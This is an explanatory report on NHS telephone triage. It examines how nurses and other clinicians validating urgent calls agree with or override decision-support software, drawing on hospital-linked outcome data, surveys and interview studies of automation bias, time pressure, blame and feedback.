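The best available evidence on the first test is *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage in England* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025). It linked hospital records to the 98,946 calls, from three providers in north-west England, in which the 2023 study had compared the two assessments. Within 24 hours of the second assessment, 21% of the patients had gone to an emergency department or been admitted to hospital.

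The nurses' decisions were far from random. Hospitals admitted 18.0% of the patients whom nurses assigned to care within two hours and 5.5% of the rest, whereas random decisions would have made admission equally likely in both groups. The call handler's triage separated patients much less clearly, with corresponding figures of 9.2% and 5.0%.

The same records can also be used to test whether the nurses merely accepted more risk. The next table, calculated from the study's figures, shows how many patients each assessment put above a given level of urgency, and how many of the later A&E attendances and admissions were among those patients.

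| Assessment and level | Share of all calls | Share of later A&E attendances | Share of later admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call handler, within 6 hours | 87% | 94% | 94% |
| Call handler, within 2 hours | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Nurse, within 6 hours | 59% | 80% | 82% |
| Nurse, within 2 hours | 20% | 49% | 45% |

At the same six-hour deadline, the call handlers' triage caught 94% of the patients who went into hospital, compared with 82% for the nurses' triage. It also wrongly flagged many more people who did not need hospital, so Sexton and colleagues describe it as more sensitive but less specific. On its own, this comparison could mean that the nurses accepted more risk when deciding whom to flag.

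But the two middle rows show that the nurses also sorted patients better. Their six-hour group had 59% of all calls and the call handlers' two-hour group had 71%, yet each included about 82% of the admissions. If the nurses had kept the software's ranking of patients and only moved the cutoff, their smaller group would have included fewer admissions.

#### How much of this is the nurse?

The improvement could have come from Odyssey, the nurses or both. Timing may also have contributed, since the nurse spoke to the patient later and symptoms can become clearer within an hour.

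The comparison is a little unfair to NHS Pathways, because some of its deadlines were for speaking to a clinician rather than being treated. The nurses' own advice could also affect who went to hospital, though this is less of a problem for admissions than for A&E attendances, because a hospital doctor has to agree that the patient needs a bed.

The results are less impressive among patients who reached an emergency department. The nurses had chosen an emergency outcome or care within an hour for 23% of those whom A&E staff judged to need immediate or very urgent care, and for 15% of those in the two lowest urgency levels. For the first triage, the figures were 53% and 45%, so both assessments separated the two groups by only about eight percentage points. Sexton and colleagues point out that urgency levels on arrival are inconsistent. The comparison also leaves out everyone who stayed at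 home.

In all, 1,725 patients (1.7% of all calls) were admitted to hospital, or needed immediate or very urgent care at A&E, after the nurse had given them an outcome less urgent than six hours. Children under five made up more than a third of those whom A&E staff judged to need immediate or very urgent care. Of the patients admitted after a less urgent outcome, 63% went home within a day, and a few of the admissions were planned.

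Sexton and colleagues conclude that nurses generally lowered urgency without putting patients at risk. The low rate supports this, but they followed patients for only 24 hours and did not count deaths outside hospital. The company behind Odyssey helped to fund the research and would welcome the result, although they report that it had no role in the design or analysis.

### How clinicians work with their software

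Interviews and surveys suggest that many clinicians treat triage software as an aid they can set aside. In the East Midlands, clinicians could choose whether to use a triage tool for call-backs. Some liked using it, some opened it only for unusual problems, and others avoided it because they felt it undermined their clinical ability. Paramedics tended to say its questions were irrelevant or made calls too long. Nurses without ambulance experience tended to prefer it. The ambulance service used AMPDS rather than NHS Pathways for the first assessment, so the details may differ in NHS 111.

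Almost all the staff Coster interviewed described a gut feeling that something was wrong with a call. Clinicians who had this feeling usually sent an ambulance. Intuition therefore seems mainly to have made them more careful, and is unlikely to explain most downgrades.

Clinicians also used judgement before they spoke to anyone. Some rang patients in queue order, while others scanned the list for people who should not wait. One saw a diabetic patient about twenty places down and rang him straight away, worried that his blood sugar was falling dangerously. A count of changed outcomes would not include that decision, even if it was very useful.

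Nurses at NHS 24, Scotland's national telephone service, expressed similar independence in a survey. *The effect of attitude to risk on decisions made by nurses* (O'Cathain, Munro and colleagues, 2007) reports responses from 265 nurses, a response rate of 57%.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition or gut reaction plays an important role in my decisions | 77% | 9% |
| It is best to avoid overriding the algorithms unless absolutely necessary | 21% | 62% |
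| The most important thing is to follow the agreed algorithms | 8% | 70% |
| I often feel I know better than the system | 25% | 34% |

The researchers then compared 211 nurses' questionnaire answers with their decisions in 231,112 calls. The nurses rated how much they agreed that they preferred an algorithm to assessing calls on their own. Those who disagreed had about 1.7 times the odds of advising self-care, compared with those who strongly agreed. Only 13 nurses strongly agreed, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Other attitudes to risk had no consistent relationship with decisions, but the questionnaire measured them poorly, so the study doesn't rule out that some nurses accept more risk.

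Overrides also don't capture all of a nurse's independent judgement. O'Cathain and colleagues explain that a nurse can reject the software's recommendation openly, or can influence it by how she moves through the questions. Suppose a caller says his chest feels "a bit tight" when he coughs. A nurse who is confident that he has a cold might open the questions for cough, while a colleague opens those for chest pain. Each may then accept the software's recommendation. The record would show that both followed the software, although each had largely decided the outcome by choosing where to start.

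*Tinkering and overruling the computer decision support system* (Wouters, Zwart and colleagues, 2020) reports both habits among Dutch nurses assessing possible heart problems. In a Dutch account of the same research, Wouters and Zwart describe nurses combining step-by-step reasoning with intuition and building a mental picture of a patient they can't see.

Researchers need to see the screen as well as hear the call to observe directly whether validators are using their own judgement. *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres*, a systematic review, describes a UK study by Murdoch and colleagues that combined 22 audio recordings of nurses' triage calls with 10 videos of them using the software. A similar study of validation could show which questions came from the software, which the nurse added and whether those changed the nurse's decision.

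### Do validators rely too much on the computer?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough scrutiny. In validation, a nurse might see "Category 3 ambulance" at the top of the record and look for reasons to agree with it. She might also accept her own program's recommendation because she has a queue of other patients.

The urgent care nurses showed little sign of deferring to NHS Pathways. They changed most of its urgency levels, and their final decisions were only loosely related to the first codes. They may still have deferred to Odyssey. Earlier work by Sexton and colleagues found that clinicians differed widely in how often they overrode it, which suggests some followed it much more closely than others.

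Validators who continue an existing NHS Pathways triage could be more easily swayed by it, since they start from answers somebody else entered. If a call handler has recorded "severe pain", the nurse may build on that answer instead of asking what the patient can still do. A trial could test this by having actors play the same patients for every validator and showing the first disposition to only half the validators.

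Some reliance on software is useful. In *A qualitative study of employees' opinions on establishing a generic call-centre*, some staff thought that compulsory decision support software would make care better and more equal, while others thought it would interfere with clinical judgement. Some also feared that the software would send more callers for face-to-face care if they exaggerated their symptoms. The study cites earlier research in which compulsory software helped to identify patients who played down their symptoms. A nurse who departs from the software whenever a caller sounds cheerful would miss some of these patients.

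### What limits a validator's judgement

#### Time

A validator with too little time may have to rely on the information already on the screen. In the 2025 study, the odds that a patient received a less urgent outcome and then went into hospital were 1.7 times as high for calls under five minutes as for calls of 10 to 15 minutes. Sexton and colleagues suggest that nurses may have left some of the software's questions unanswered in the short calls.

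The difference may not be entirely due to haste. If short calls more often end with a less urgent outcome, more of them can meet the definition, even if nurses are just as accurate. The researchers also found no difference between short and medium-length calls when they used A&E urgency levels instead of admissions. The odds of admission after a less urgent outcome were 1.7 times as high between midnight and 6am as in the afternoon, but the study can't show whether tired staff, closed services or sicker callers were responsible.

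Clinicians in the East Midlands aimed to ring patients within an hour, but could take two hours at busy times and sometimes four at the peak. A mental health nurse there said that she and her colleagues might take 30 to 40 calls in a 12-hour shift. That leaves 18 to 24 minutes for each call, including notes, referrals and breaks. *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* (2026) describes similar work elsewhere, in which staff talk to the caller, use decision support, read health records and write notes under time pressure. This mental effort can make them less attentive to the caller.

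#### Blame

If a nurse cancels an ambulance and the patient dies, an investigator can trace the decision to her, but if she sends an unnecessary one, it would be hard to connect her decision to a longer wait for a stroke patient elsewhere. She therefore has a personal reason to be more cautious than is best for patients overall. One clinician told Coster about a colleague who had missed a serious problem in a case that went to court.

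The Scottish nurses seemed to feel conflicting pressures to avoid risk and to limit referrals. In the survey, 74% agreed that a nurse must not take any risks with physical illness, but 75% agreed that it was important not to overload busy services. Only 13% thought that avoiding one missed patient who needed care justified 100 unnecessary referrals. O'Cathain and colleagues describe earlier interviews in which some nurses saw following the software as the low-risk choice. A nurse may reasonably expect a decision that matches the software's recommendation to be easier to defend.

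#### Rules on departing from the software

Call handlers have far less freedom than validators. In the East Midlands they followed scripts, but used to be able to raise a concern about any call that worried them. By the time of Coster's interviews, managers were discouraging this except for three conditions that AMPDS was known to under-triage. Some call handlers feared serious cases would be missed, while clinicians and managers thought unnecessary concerns had been adding to their workload.

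How freely validators can use their own judgement depends partly on the product they use. NHS Pathways has a version for clinicians, Pathways Clinical Consultation Support (PaCCS). Harley writes in *Pathways Clinical Consultation Support (PaCCS)* that it presents the NHS Pathways content in a consultation format rather than as a fixed series of questions. This should make it easier for a nurse to follow up an unexpected answer, though the content still comes from the same system the call handler uses.

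NHS England now requires clinicians in 999 control rooms to use decision-support software, so the optional use that Coster found would no longer meet the national specification. The rule on restarting the response clock also encourages clinicians to agree with the software, because a paramedic who speeds up an ambulance on their own judgement makes the service's response time look worse than if the software had agreed.

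#### Feedback

A validator usually speaks to a patient once and may never learn whether the decision was right. Most of the staff Coster interviewed found call audits helpful, although some clinicians thought the audits focused too much on customer service. An audit can establish whether a nurse asked about chest pain, but somebody has to check the hospital record to find out whether the patient had a heart attack that night.

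Even complete feedback would give each nurse few cases to learn from. The 2025 study found about 1,470 admissions after a less urgent outcome, spread over 253 clinicians and 18 months, or about six per clinician. Only about two of those six patients would have stayed in hospital for more than a day, and some of them would have become worse even though the decision was sound. Sexton and colleagues suggest that providers monitor differences between staff, services and times of day, but a provider would have to combine several years of records to tell whether a nurse's poor results were due to carelessness or bad luck.
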